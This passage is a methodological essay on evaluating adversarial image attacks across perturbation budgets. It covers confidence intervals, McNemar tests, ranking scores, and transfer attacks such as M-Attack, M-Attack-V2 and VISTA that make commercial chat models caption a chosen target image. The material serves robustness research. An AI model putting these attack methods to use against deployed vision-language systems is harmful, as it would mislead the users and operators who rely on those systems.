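A success curve can also be flat because the attack doesn't use the larger budget, as with AdvINN. If the realised change doubles and success stays level below 100%, the attack is using the larger budget without succeeding more often.

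### How much of the gap could be chance

The rates in the invented example are exact, but a real experiment estimates them from a limited number of inputs. With 100 inputs, 20 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%, and 4 successes give about 2% to 10%. These are Wilson intervals. For an observed success rate p on n inputs, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

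*EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents against attacks, uses Wilson intervals because they stay between 0% and 100% and remain accurate for small samples near either limit. When an attack fails on all 100 inputs, the simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the attack could never succeed. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 3.7%.

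Ratios of success rates are especially unstable when the rates are close to zero. On 100 inputs at ε = 4, A should succeed about 11 times and B about 4 times, a ratio of 2.75. If B happened to succeed 6 times, the ratio would fall to 1.8, and if B succeeded twice, it would rise to 5.5.

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks run on the same inputs, because they ignore which inputs each attack fooled. Suppose one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 inputs and another on 12, with this overlap:

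| | Second attack succeeds | Second attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| First attack succeeds | 8 | 12 |
| First attack fails | 4 | 76 |

McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which exactly one attack succeeds. There are 16 of these, and the first attack succeeded on 12. If the attacks were equally good, which one succeeded on each of these inputs would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is 3.8%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

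This is the exact version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false alarm rate averaged about 2%, although the threshold allowed 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any scenario. For 12 against 4, the mid-p value is 0.049.

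The p-value for the same data can therefore fall on either side of 0.05 depending on the version of the test, and the researcher has to pick a version before seeing the results. Either way, the evidence is modest. An approximate 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from just above 0 to about 16 points.

The exact p-value depends on how many inputs both attacks succeeded on, as well as on each attack's total. With the same totals of 20 and 12, it would be 0.008 if the first attack had succeeded alone on 8 inputs and the second on none, and 0.22 if their successes had not overlapped. Readers can't calculate the p-value from success rates alone, so researchers should publish each attack's result for every input.

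The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if the same attack wins them all. This makes it nearly useless at the floor and ceiling. Suppose A fools every picture that B fools. A researcher would need about 22 inputs at ε = 8, 80 at ε = 4 and 173 at ε = 32 to expect six disagreements. With 50 inputs, A's lead would probably be significant at ε = 8 but not at ε = 4 or ε = 32, even though its advantage is the same at all three. A lead that is significant at one budget but not at another is therefore no evidence that the advantage changed.

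Testing whether the advantage changes with the budget takes more data. Attack C's odds ratio over B is four times as large at ε = 4 as at ε = 16. If the results are treated as independent, a test with 100 inputs at each budget would detect even this large a change only about half the time. Rohrer and Arslan also note that it takes surprisingly large samples to show that an effect is weaker in one group than in another.

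### Repeats and multiple comparisons

Sample sizes can be smaller than they look. Running an attack from three random starting points on 100 pictures gives 300 results from only 100 independent pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested 90 altered portraits made from photographs of only ten people. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics paper with three repeats for each test scene, warns that McNemar's test treats repeats as independent and may give p-values that are too small. It instead uses a bootstrap, which resamples whole scenes with replacement 20,000 times, keeping each scene's repeats together, and recalculates the result each time.

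For attacks, the unit to draw is the source picture, together with its results for every attack, budget and repeat. The same procedure gives an interval for the budget factor and for its change between the small and large budgets. It can't account for a vendor changing the victim model or for a different choice of tuning inputs.

A comparison with four budgets, five victim models and three definitions of success produces 60 gaps. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about three of them could look significant even if the attacks were equally good. One remedy is Holm's correction, which *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, applies to a set of eight tests. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If four budgets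 give p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.30, then 0.004 passes because it is below 0.0125, but 0.02 fails because it is above 0.0167, so only one gap counts as significant.

With 60 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0008, which can hide real differences. It's usually better to name one main comparison in advance, such as the gap at the conservative budget on one victim model, and present the rest as description. Averaging results across different definitions of success to get fewer tests is a bad idea. *PACE* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, does not pool success rates across benchmarks because each one defines success differently.

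### What each pattern allows a researcher to conclude

The table assumes that the attack with the higher success rate is the same at every budget where there is a gap.

| Pattern | Possible readings | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at every budget | One attack needs less budget across the tested range. Its advantage may be constant, or may grow or shrink with ε. | The budget factor at several success rates, with intervals |
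| Gap only at small budgets | Both attacks reach the ceiling at large budgets, or the weaker one catches up when it has more room. | Whether both are near 100% at the large budget, and whether they level off at the same rate |
| Gap only at large budgets | Both attacks are at the floor at small budgets, or one makes better use of extra room, or the other has hit a plateau. | Success at budgets between the small and the large one, and the realised perturbation |
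| No gap at any budget | The attacks are about equally good, or every budget is at the floor or ceiling, or there are too few inputs to tell. | Whether the interval for the gap rules out a difference large enough to matter |

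## When the ranking changes with the budget, and what a single score hides

If two attacks' success curves cross, one attack is better at small budgets and the other at large ones, so which is better overall depends on which budgets matter. Benchmarks often reduce each curve to a single score, and the choice of which budgets to include in that score and how to weight them determines how much each budget matters in the ranking.

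### Attacks that gain more from a large budget

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues tested how transfer attacks respond to the budget. They ran untargeted attacks on the 1,000 photographs from the 2017 NIPS contest, using ResNet50 as the surrogate, and averaged the success rate over 17 victim models. Three of the victims had undergone adversarial training, and one was the surrogate itself. They raised the ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.08 in steps of 0.01 (about 2.6 to 20.4 on the 0–255 scale) and kept each attack's step size at a tenth of the budget.

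For most attacks, success rose at a similar rate as the budget grew. It rose more steeply for FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA, which did extremely well at large budgets but lost more than the others at small ones. Zheng and colleagues graph and describe this pattern, but they don't name pairs of attacks that swap places or give the budgets at which the curves cross.

Their explanation is that these four attacks are designed to make meaningful changes to a picture, which require a larger budget. Most transfer attacks add whatever noise increases the surrogate's error fastest. FIA and NAA instead weaken the features that identify the object and strengthen unimportant ones, while DRA and IAA move the picture away from what is typical of its class. At a budget of 0.01, LGV, one of the ordinary attacks, made the victim model mistake a dam for a groyne, which is a similar structure. The other four all failed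 on the same picture at 0.01, but at 0.04 they drew the model's attention away from the dam. In another demonstration, IAA changed the model's answer from "dam" to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble" as the budget grew, and bubble-like patterns became visible in the picture only at the larger budgets.

This is plausible, but a few pictures aren't enough to establish it. Zheng and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could, and they describe adjusting only the step size to the budget. If the other settings of these four attacks suit large budgets, poor tuning at small budgets could produce the same steep curves. Retuning every attack at 0.01 would show how much of the drop remains.

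The main BlackboxBench ranking of untargeted ℓ∞ attacks uses a single budget of 0.03, towards the lower end of this range. All four attacks would probably score better at 0.06.

BlackboxBench also covers score-based attacks, which repeatedly query the victim model and use the confidence scores it returns. Here the report gives some numbers:

| Budget | 1/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack | 27% | 100% |
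| Square Attack | 31% | 100% |
| Highest of all the attacks | 31% (MCG) | 100% |
| Lowest of all the attacks | not given | 79% (NES) |

In Zheng and colleagues' results, Square Attack, which uses no surrogate model, ties with MCG at 1/255, and every attack except NES reaches 100% at 32/255. The results at the smallest and largest budgets therefore don't support their conclusion that four attacks that also use a surrogate (MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack) do better than the rest at any budget. Any lead must come from the budgets in between.

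Changing the amount of computation can also change how attacks rank. Most of the transfer attacks improved up to about 50 iterations and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM and several related attacks did best with ten iterations and got worse with more. A comparison at 50 iterations would therefore understate how well those attacks can perform, even though every attack ran for the same number of iterations.

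### Rankings that don't carry over to other models

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) compared an unusually large set of 576 white-box attacks and found that none was the best at every budget. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the choice of whether to start from a random point. They then recombined the parts to produce the 576 attacks, 568 of which were new.

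They then ranked the attacks over the whole range of budgets and checked whether the ranking on one dataset held on another. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ranking on MNIST's handwritten digits carried over almost perfectly to a dataset of clothing pictures, and the ranking on one network-intrusion dataset carried over to another. The CIFAR-10 ranking didn't carry over to any other dataset under any norm.

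Adversarial training changed the order even more in some cases. Sheatsley and colleagues identified the ten best attacks on an undefended MNIST model under the ℓ2 norm. On the adversarially trained version, the same ten attacks had a median rank of 445th out of 576. So if one attack beats another at every budget, this has been shown only for the models tested, and researchers should check a defended model before claiming more.

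The same experiments show how much a ranking can depend on the score. On the graph of accuracy against budget, DeepFool and another ℓ2 attack, FAB, made the accuracy of an MNIST model fall almost vertically at very small budgets, while the C&W attack looked only moderate. But neither DeepFool nor FAB got the accuracy below 1%, a traditional test of success. By that test their required budget was infinite, and they ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 ℓ2 attacks, while C&W ranked 69th.

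Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the 1% test is too crude and that a score should cover the whole range of budgets. They are right for most purposes, but the test would still be useful to someone who needs an attack to work on nearly every input.

### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) designed a score of this kind in *AttackBench*. They object that the success rate at one ε gives no information about other budgets, and that neither this rate nor the median smallest budget shows how far an attack is from the best possible result.

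AttackBench covers 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, because several libraries implement the same attack. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models, nearly always with default settings. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AttackBench counts the passes with code wrapped around the victim model and stops an attack that exceeds the cap. It then keeps the smallest successful perturbation the attack has found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a larger one. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

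For each picture, AttackBench then takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Plotting robust accuracy from these values gives a best-per-input curve, which stands in for the unknown true curve. An attack's optimality on one model is:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − S) / (ρ·ε₀ − S*)

- ρ is the model's clean accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly without an attack.
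- ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best-per-input curve reaches 0% robust accuracy.
- S is the area under the attack's own robust-accuracy curve between 0 and ε₀.
- S* is the same area for the best-per-input curve.

An attack that never succeeded within ε₀ would leave an area of ρ·ε₀ and score 0, while one that matches the best result on every picture scores 1. The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, which seems to be a misprint, since the text describes clean accuracy. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average optimality over models.

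The areas are easier to understand as averages. A picture adds to the area for as long as it survives the attack, so its contribution is its smallest successful budget, capped at ε₀. Suppose a model classifies four pictures correctly and two attacks need these budgets:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Mean, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 6.0 |
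| Attack Q | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Best per picture | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |

Even the better attack needs a budget of 9 on the hardest picture, so ε₀ is 9. P's optimality is (9 − 6)/(9 − 5.5), or 0.86, and Q's is (9 − 6.25)/(9 − 5.5), or 0.79. P's 12 on the last picture counts as 9, as would any larger budget.

Because the score adds up distances, the same percentage improvement counts for more on a hard picture than on an easy one. Halving the budget for picture 3 from 8 to 4 improves the score four times as much as halving the budget for picture 1 from 2 to 1. That's a drawback for anyone who mainly cares about small budgets.

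On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, two versions of the APGD attack had the highest average optimality, at 97.6% and 97.5%. One implementation of DeepFool scored only 46.8%, although it succeeded on 98.3% of images when there was no limit on perturbation size. The success rate without such a limit is therefore a poor way to rank attacks.

The choice of implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97% with code from one library and 39.1% with its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two implementations used different loss functions by default.

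On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. The low score reflects a search for the smallest ε under a cap on passes, so it doesn't show that ART's version would do badly in a single run at ε = 8/255.

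### The winner can depend on the yardstick

Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to build ensembles of attacks, which they compared with AutoAttack. They started with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and a total number of queries to divide among them. Their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises average optimality most per extra query. They chose the shares using 17 defended models and tested the ensembles on another 13, with 1,000 images for each model.

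AutoAttack tests one ε at a time and doesn't return a smallest change for each picture. To get a curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the number of the 13 test models on which their largest ensemble, with 12,000 queries, matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | By area under the whole curve | At the standard ε |
|---|---|---|
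| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

For ℓ∞ attacks, the standard ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. At these budgets, the ensemble beats AutoAttack on only one model and ties it on four. On five of the 13 models, the ensemble beats AutoAttack by area but loses to it at the standard ε. A paper would rank the ensemble above AutoAttack for ℓ∞ attacks if it reported only the area, and below it if it reported only results at the standard ε.

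The differences are tiny, though. The ensemble's average ℓ∞ optimality is 99.57%, compared with about 99.2% for AutoAttack. At the standard ε, the ensemble's worst result leaves the model with 0.9 points more robust accuracy than AutoAttack does, or nine images out of 1,000. Strong white-box attacks all come close to the smallest known perturbations, so their curves can differ only slightly. Transfer attacks usually fall much further short, so their curves can cross by a wider margin.

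Each measure also favours the method built for it. Scionis and colleagues point out that a test at one ε suits AutoAttack, because they chose their ensemble for its performance over whole curves. By the same reasoning, the area comparison suits the ensemble, which they selected using the same score they then used to rank it. Where a robust-accuracy curve is flattening out, the straight line between two points lies above it and makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. The average scores are only a third of a point apart, so even a small error of this kind could change the winner on some models.

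At the standard ε, AutoAttack also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 on the ℓ∞ test models, while the ensemble had 12,000. AutoAttack is the better choice for rating a model only at 8/255, because it did at least as well on 12 of the 13 models with far fewer queries. The ensemble gets the whole curve from one set of runs, which is a good reason to prefer it when the curve is needed.

Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences changes with ε. They used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. Yet they found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross at a budget above the standard ε. Most of the ℓ∞ rank changes must therefore happen at smaller budgets or between models that are almost tied.

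These crossings show that a model ranking at the usual ε can be a poor guide to the ranking at a smaller one. They are between models under the same attack, so they aren't evidence that the ranking of attacks changes too.

### How the upper limit picks the winner

An area score needs an upper limit, and that limit alone can decide which attack wins. Take two more invented attacks, C and D (this C is unrelated to the attack C in the previous section). Both start from 0% success at ε = 0:

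| | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Attack D | 5% | 35% | 90% |

If we join these points with straight lines, the curves cross at a budget of about 9.1, with C better below that budget and D better above it.

The average success over a range of budgets is the area under the success curve divided by the width of the range. For C, the area is 40 between 0 and 4, 120 between 4 and 8, and 400 between 8 and 16. The total is 560, so the average is 560/16, or 35.0%. For D, the areas are 10, 80 and 500, which gives an average of 36.9%, 1.9 points higher than C's.

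If the range stops at 8, C's average is 160/8, or 20.0%, and D's is 90/8, or 11.3%. Now C is ahead by almost 9 points. The success rates at 4, 8 and 16 are the same in both calculations.

The averages are equal when the upper limit is about 14.9, well above the point where the curves cross. With a limit of 12, D succeeds more often at the limit itself (62.5% against 50% for C), but C still has the higher average (28.3% against 23.8%) because the average includes the small budgets, where D does worse. An author who sets the upper limit after seeing the curves can therefore choose which attack wins, so the limit should be planned in advance along with the grid.

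### What each summary score weights

Other common scores also disagree about C and D:

| Score | Attack C | Attack D | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at ε = 8 | 40% | 35% | C |
| Average success by area, up to 8 | 20.0% | 11.3% | C |
| Average success by area, up to 16 | 35.0% | 36.9% | D |
| Median smallest budget (lower is better) | 12.0 | 10.2 | D |
| Plain mean over 4, 8 and 16 | 40.0% | 43.3% | D |
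| Plain mean over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 27.0% | 26.8% | C |

**Area** gives every unit of ε the same weight. Up to 16, half the weight goes to budgets above 8 and a quarter to budgets below 4. Plotting ε on a scale where each doubling has equal width gives small budgets more weight, but this scale has no zero, so the researcher must also choose a lower limit. On this scale, D leads by 41.3% to 40.0% from 4 to 16, but C leads by 25.6% to 22.0% from 1 to 16.

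**The median smallest budget** is the budget at which an attack succeeds on half of the inputs, so it does not reflect the rest of the curve. Comparing attacks at a different success rate can reverse their ranking. To succeed on 30% of inputs, C needs a budget of 6.0 and D needs 7.3. The median is also undefined for an attack that never reaches 50%, which is common for transfer attacks on well-defended models.

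**The plain mean over reported budgets** is the number in a table's "average" column. It weights every budget equally, so it depends on the choice of budgets. In the table above, D leads by 3.3 points over the original three budgets. Adding columns for 1 and 2 gives C a narrow lead, while adding only a column for 12 would widen D's lead to 5.6 points. Plain means are comparable only between papers that report the same budgets.

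**Adversarial hypervolume**, designed for rating models, averages a model's confidence in the right answer over budgets up to a chosen maximum. Unlike a success rate, it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. But an attack can improve its score by lowering the model's confidence without changing the model's answer. The measure also requires the model's confidence scores, which many commercial services don't provide, and it has the same problem with the upper limit as area does.

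### Scores that depend on the other attacks

The scores for C and D in the table depend only on each attack's own results. Optimality in AttackBench also depends on the other attacks in the pool, because they determine the best-per-input curve and the upper limit ε₀.

Suppose the pool contains only C and D, and together they succeed on every picture once the budget reaches 16. Then ε₀ is 16 and D has the higher optimality. Now suppose the pool gains a third attack that succeeds on every picture by ε = 8, with an average success rate of 50% up to that point. If it needs no more budget than C or D on any picture, it sets the whole best-per-input curve. ε₀ falls to 8, so C scores 20.0/50, or 0.40, and D scores 11.3/50, or about 0.23, which puts C ahead of D even though neither attack has been rerun.

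Averaging over models can cause a similar reversal even when ε₀ stays the same. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 on an undefended model and 0.5 on a defended one, while a second attack scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first attack leads on average, 0.70 to 0.65. If a new attack doubles the best average success on the undefended model, the original two attacks' scores there are halved, and the second attack leads the first, 0.50 to 0.475.

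AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, stores every attack's curve. When someone adds an attack, it recalculates all the scores without repeating old runs. This keeps the current ranking consistent, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. A paper that reports an optimality score should state which attacks were in the pool and publish the smallest successful budget for each input, so that others can recalculate the score.

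"The best result in the pool" can also have two meanings. Sheatsley and colleagues compare each attack with the best single attack at each budget. For C and D at ε = 8, that is C, with 40%. AttackBench takes the best attack separately for each picture. The result is still 40% if D fools only pictures that C also fools, but it is 75% if their successes don't overlap. AttackBench's standard is at least as demanding, and it better reflects what a white-box attacker could do by running both attacks and keeping whichever result works.

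### When one budget should decide

If a contest or testing standard limits changes to 8/255, C is the better attack, because it succeeds on 40% of inputs and D on 35%. D's better average over budgets up to 16/255 is irrelevant here, since about 85% of the area behind that average comes from budgets the rules forbid. With 100 inputs, however, C's 5-point lead could easily be chance.

When several budgets are possible and their probabilities are known, the score should weight each budget by its probability. The 2017 NIPS contest chose budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, so if each was equally likely, the right score for an entrant was the plain mean over the four. By interpolation, C would average 42.5% and D 48.1%, so D would be the better entry. An entrant who could change methods with the budget would do better by using C at 4 and 8 and D at 12 and 16, for an average of 53.1%.

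When nobody knows which budgets matter, researchers should publish each attack's whole curve and say roughly where the curves cross. To claim that two attacks swap places, they need a lead on each side of the crossing that is too large to be due to chance. Scionis and colleagues give similar advice for choosing between defences. They note that an area score can't show whether a model is more robust to small changes than to large ones, and recommend considering which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

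Evidence that an attack copes well with tight budgets has to come from success rates at the conservative budget and below, not from the area under the whole curve. D has a larger area than C up to ε = 16 but succeeds a quarter as often at ε = 4.

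## Judging published results on commercial image-reading models

Several recent papers on transfer attacks against commercial chat models use nearly the same test, and most report results at more than one budget. The test comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced a transfer attack called M-Attack. The rest of the title claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 but doesn't name a budget.

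Two later papers follow its design. One is the M-Attack-V2 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and the other is *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), which proposes an attack called VISTA. Each uses 100 pairs of photographs. As in the FRA-Attack tests, the aim is to make a chat model describe the second picture in a pair instead of the first, and a language model judges the result, but here a similarity score of 0.3 is enough for success. Both papers report their main results at ε = 16 and add results at ε = 4 and 8 in an appendix.

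They also report keyword matching. Each target picture has a short list of keywords, and the judge checks how many of them the caption mentions or implies. Zhao and colleagues set thresholds at a quarter, a half and all of the keywords. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give every target three keywords and count captions that match at least one, at least two or all three.

M-Attack's success rates have fallen as vendors released new models. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured success rates of 18%, 63% and 96% at ε = 4, 8 and 16. On GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues measured 4%, 23% and 40% at the same budgets. M-Attack therefore did better on GPT-5 at ε = 8 than on GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16. The two papers used different judges, which may explain part of the difference, but a success rate means little without the model version and the date of the test.

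### M-Attack-V2 at three budgets

These are the success rates that Zhao and colleagues report for three of their five victim models. Each cell gives the results at ε = 4, 8 and 16, in that order.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2%, 1%, 2% | 2%, 2%, 3% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| SSA-CWA | 4%, 2%, 11% | 2%, 7%, 12% | 1%, 7%, 26% |
| AnyAttack | 0%, 3%, 28% | 0%, 5%, 19% | 1%, 9%, 49% |
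| M-Attack | 4%, 23%, 40% | 8%, 18%, 40% | 24%, 75%, 95% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 13%, 44%, 68% | 20%, 51%, 64% | 57%, 98%, 100% |

At ε = 4, no attack exceeds 20% on any GPT-6 model, including GPT-6 Luna, which is not in the table. At ε = 8, M-Attack-V2 reaches 44% to 51% on those models, while M-Attack reaches at most 23%.

A budget that leaves attacks near the floor on one victim can be the most useful for comparing them on another. At ε = 4, M-Attack gets only 4% on GPT-6 Astra, but on Grok 4.7 the same budget gives the widest gap between the two best attacks, 57% to 24%. At ε = 16, both attacks are near the ceiling on Grok but 28 points apart on Astra. The most useful budget also depends on which attacks are being compared. On Astra, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA look equally poor at ε = 4 and 8, and AnyAttack pulls ahead only at ε = 16.

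The keyword scores can help compare attacks when judged success is near 100%. On Grok at ε = 16, M-Attack-V2 leads by only 100% to 95% on judged success, but by 50% to 40% on captions that match every keyword. At ε = 8, its lead on that keyword score is 40% to 20%.

Even failed attacks score above zero on the loosest keyword measure, which requires a caption to match a quarter of the keywords. AttackVLM almost never succeeds according to the judge, yet 12% to 18% of its captions reach this threshold, whatever the budget or victim. Unrelated photographs evidently share keywords fairly often, so M-Attack's 21% on this measure, on Astra at ε = 4, is mostly coincidence.

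### Does M-Attack-V2 tolerate tight budgets especially well?

M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack at ε = 4 on all five victims. The stronger claim, that tight budgets suit it particularly well, would require its advantage to grow as ε shrinks. Interpolating between the published budgets gives a rough estimate of the budget factor:

| Victim and success rate | M-Attack-V2 needs | M-Attack needs | Budget factor |
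|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 20% | 4.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40% | 7.3 | 16 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% | 4.0 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 40% | 6.3 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.7, 57% | 4.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.7, 75% | 5.4 | 8.0 | 1.5 |

On the two GPT-6 models, the factor is larger at the higher success rate, and on Grok it barely changes. With 100 pairs these estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that M-Attack-V2's advantage grows at small budgets. It is a better attack over the whole range, partly because it uses more of the budget.

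M-Attack-V2 is the strongest of the five attacks at every budget in Zhao and colleagues' budget table, and they say it is the strongest method at every budget. But two of the closest rivals, FOA-Attack and MPCAttack, appear only in the comparison at ε = 16, where they reach 44% and 48% on Astra, ahead of M-Attack's 40%. The paper doesn't show how they would do against M-Attack-V2 at ε = 4.

The surrogates also differ. M-Attack-V2 uses a new set of four CLIP encoders, chosen for their variety. When Zhao and colleagues removed its two main components but kept the new surrogates, it still scored 49% on Astra and 32% on Luna, compared with 40% and 24% for M-Attack. So the surrogates and the remaining changes may account for 9 points of its lead on Astra and 8 on Luna.

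A matched test compared M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack using exactly the same surrogates for both. M-Attack-V2 won by 74% to 48% on Astra and by 81% to 49% on Luna, while the two were within a percentage point of each other on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok and Gemini. Comparisons of attack methods should match surrogates in this way, but this test covers only ε = 16.

### When the same experiment gives different answers

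Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2's success at ε = 16 in several places. Three of these results come from 100 pairs and, as far as the paper shows, the same settings. A fourth comes from 1,000 pairs.

| Victim | Main results | Budget comparison | Step-size comparison | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 68% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 64% | 69% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 58% | 72% | 61% |
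| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 94% | 100% | 88% |

On the three GPT-6 models, the 100-pair results differ by 8 to 18 points. M-Attack's results also vary. At its usual step size, it scores 40% on GPT-6.1 Sol in the main results but 31% in the step-size comparison.

The paper doesn't explain the differences, but it gives some clues. The chat models ran with default sampling, so they can caption the same picture differently each time. The researchers regenerated the altered pictures for some experiments, and they note that vendors update their models. On Luna, the difference between 58% and 76% may not be due to chance alone. It would be about 2.8 standard errors even if each run had used a fresh set of pictures, and runs on the same pictures should agree more closely than runs on different ones.

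This variation does not show up in the older attacks' scores at ε = 16, which are identical in the main results and the budget comparison, including every keyword score. Zhao and colleagues apparently reused those scores and reran only M-Attack-V2. Its lead over M-Attack on Astra is therefore 20 points in one set of results and 28 in the other, and its lead on Luna is 52 points in one and 34 in the other.

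This affects the paper's claim that the gap between attacks is largest at ε = 8. On Astra, the gap between M-Attack-V2 and M-Attack is 21 points at ε = 8. The gap at ε = 16 is larger if we use the score from the budget comparison, so the claim fails, but smaller if we use the score from the main results, so the claim holds by one point. On Grok, the gap is largest at ε = 4 whichever score we use.

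A gap of less than ten points on one victim, from one run of 100 pairs, should therefore count as a tie when the success rates are in the middle of the range. Rates near zero vary less, so a smaller gap there can reflect a real difference. On Astra at ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 13 times and M-Attack 4 times. Even if no pair was a success for both, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.049, and any overlap makes it smaller. But the test accounts only for the choice of pictures, and the paper has no repeat at ε = 4 to show how much the rates vary between runs.

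Averages over several victim models hold up better across experiments than figures for single models. M-Attack-V2's mean lead over M-Attack on these five models is 21 points in the main results, 19 in the budget comparison and 21 with 1,000 pairs.

Cost is a poor reason to skip repeat tests. According to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's price list, captioning a picture with three commercial models and judging the results costs less than two cents. Running 900 altered pictures through the models again, enough to cover three attacks at three budgets, would cost about $16.

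### VISTA on three victims

VISTA asks a chat model questions about a picture to find out which regions to alter most. The version in the budget comparison, VISTA-Victim, puts these questions to the victim itself. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report these success rates:

| Budget and attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4, M-Attack | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| ε = 4, FOA-Attack | 20% | 12% | 3% |
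| ε = 4, VISTA-Victim | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| ε = 8, M-Attack | 63% | 45% | 4% |
| ε = 8, FOA-Attack | 66% | 42% | 5% |
| ε = 8, VISTA-Victim | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| ε = 16, M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| ε = 16, FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| ε = 16, VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The claim that VISTA-Victim is "better at tight budgets" holds for one victim at one budget, GPT-5 at ε = 8. There it leads M-Attack by 19 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.02 however much the two attacks' successes overlap. At ε = 4 it leads FOA-Attack by 6 points, and the p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.46 depending on the overlap, which the paper doesn't report.

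On Gemini, the three attacks are level at every budget. On Claude, they all fail at ε = 4 and 8, and VISTA-Victim takes a large lead only at ε = 16. Its advantage therefore depends on a large budget rather than showing tolerance of a small one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this and name small budgets as a weakness in their conclusion. Since success on Claude jumps from 5% to 70% between ε = 8 and 16, a run at about ε = 11 would have been more informative than the one at ε = 4.

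VISTA-Victim also has the advantage of sending the victim 121 queries for each picture, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack send none. A second version, VISTA-Proxy, queries an open model instead and doesn't contact the victim until the test. At ε = 16 it scored 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini and 64% on Claude, so without the victim queries the lead over M-Attack disappears on GPT-5 and Gemini. VISTA-Proxy is the fair comparison for M-Attack, but the budget comparison omits it.

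The keyword scores also complicate the result on GPT-5 at ε = 8:

| | Judged success | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 63% | 58% | 31% | 7% |
| FOA-Attack | 66% | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| VISTA-Victim | 82% | 74% | 20% | 12% |

VISTA-Victim comes first on three measures and last on the fourth. Subtracting neighbouring columns shows why, as 54 of its 100 captions match exactly one keyword, compared with 27 of M-Attack's. It seems to get one element of the target into the caption more often, but two or more elements less often. Whether that makes it the better attack depends on what the attacker needs.

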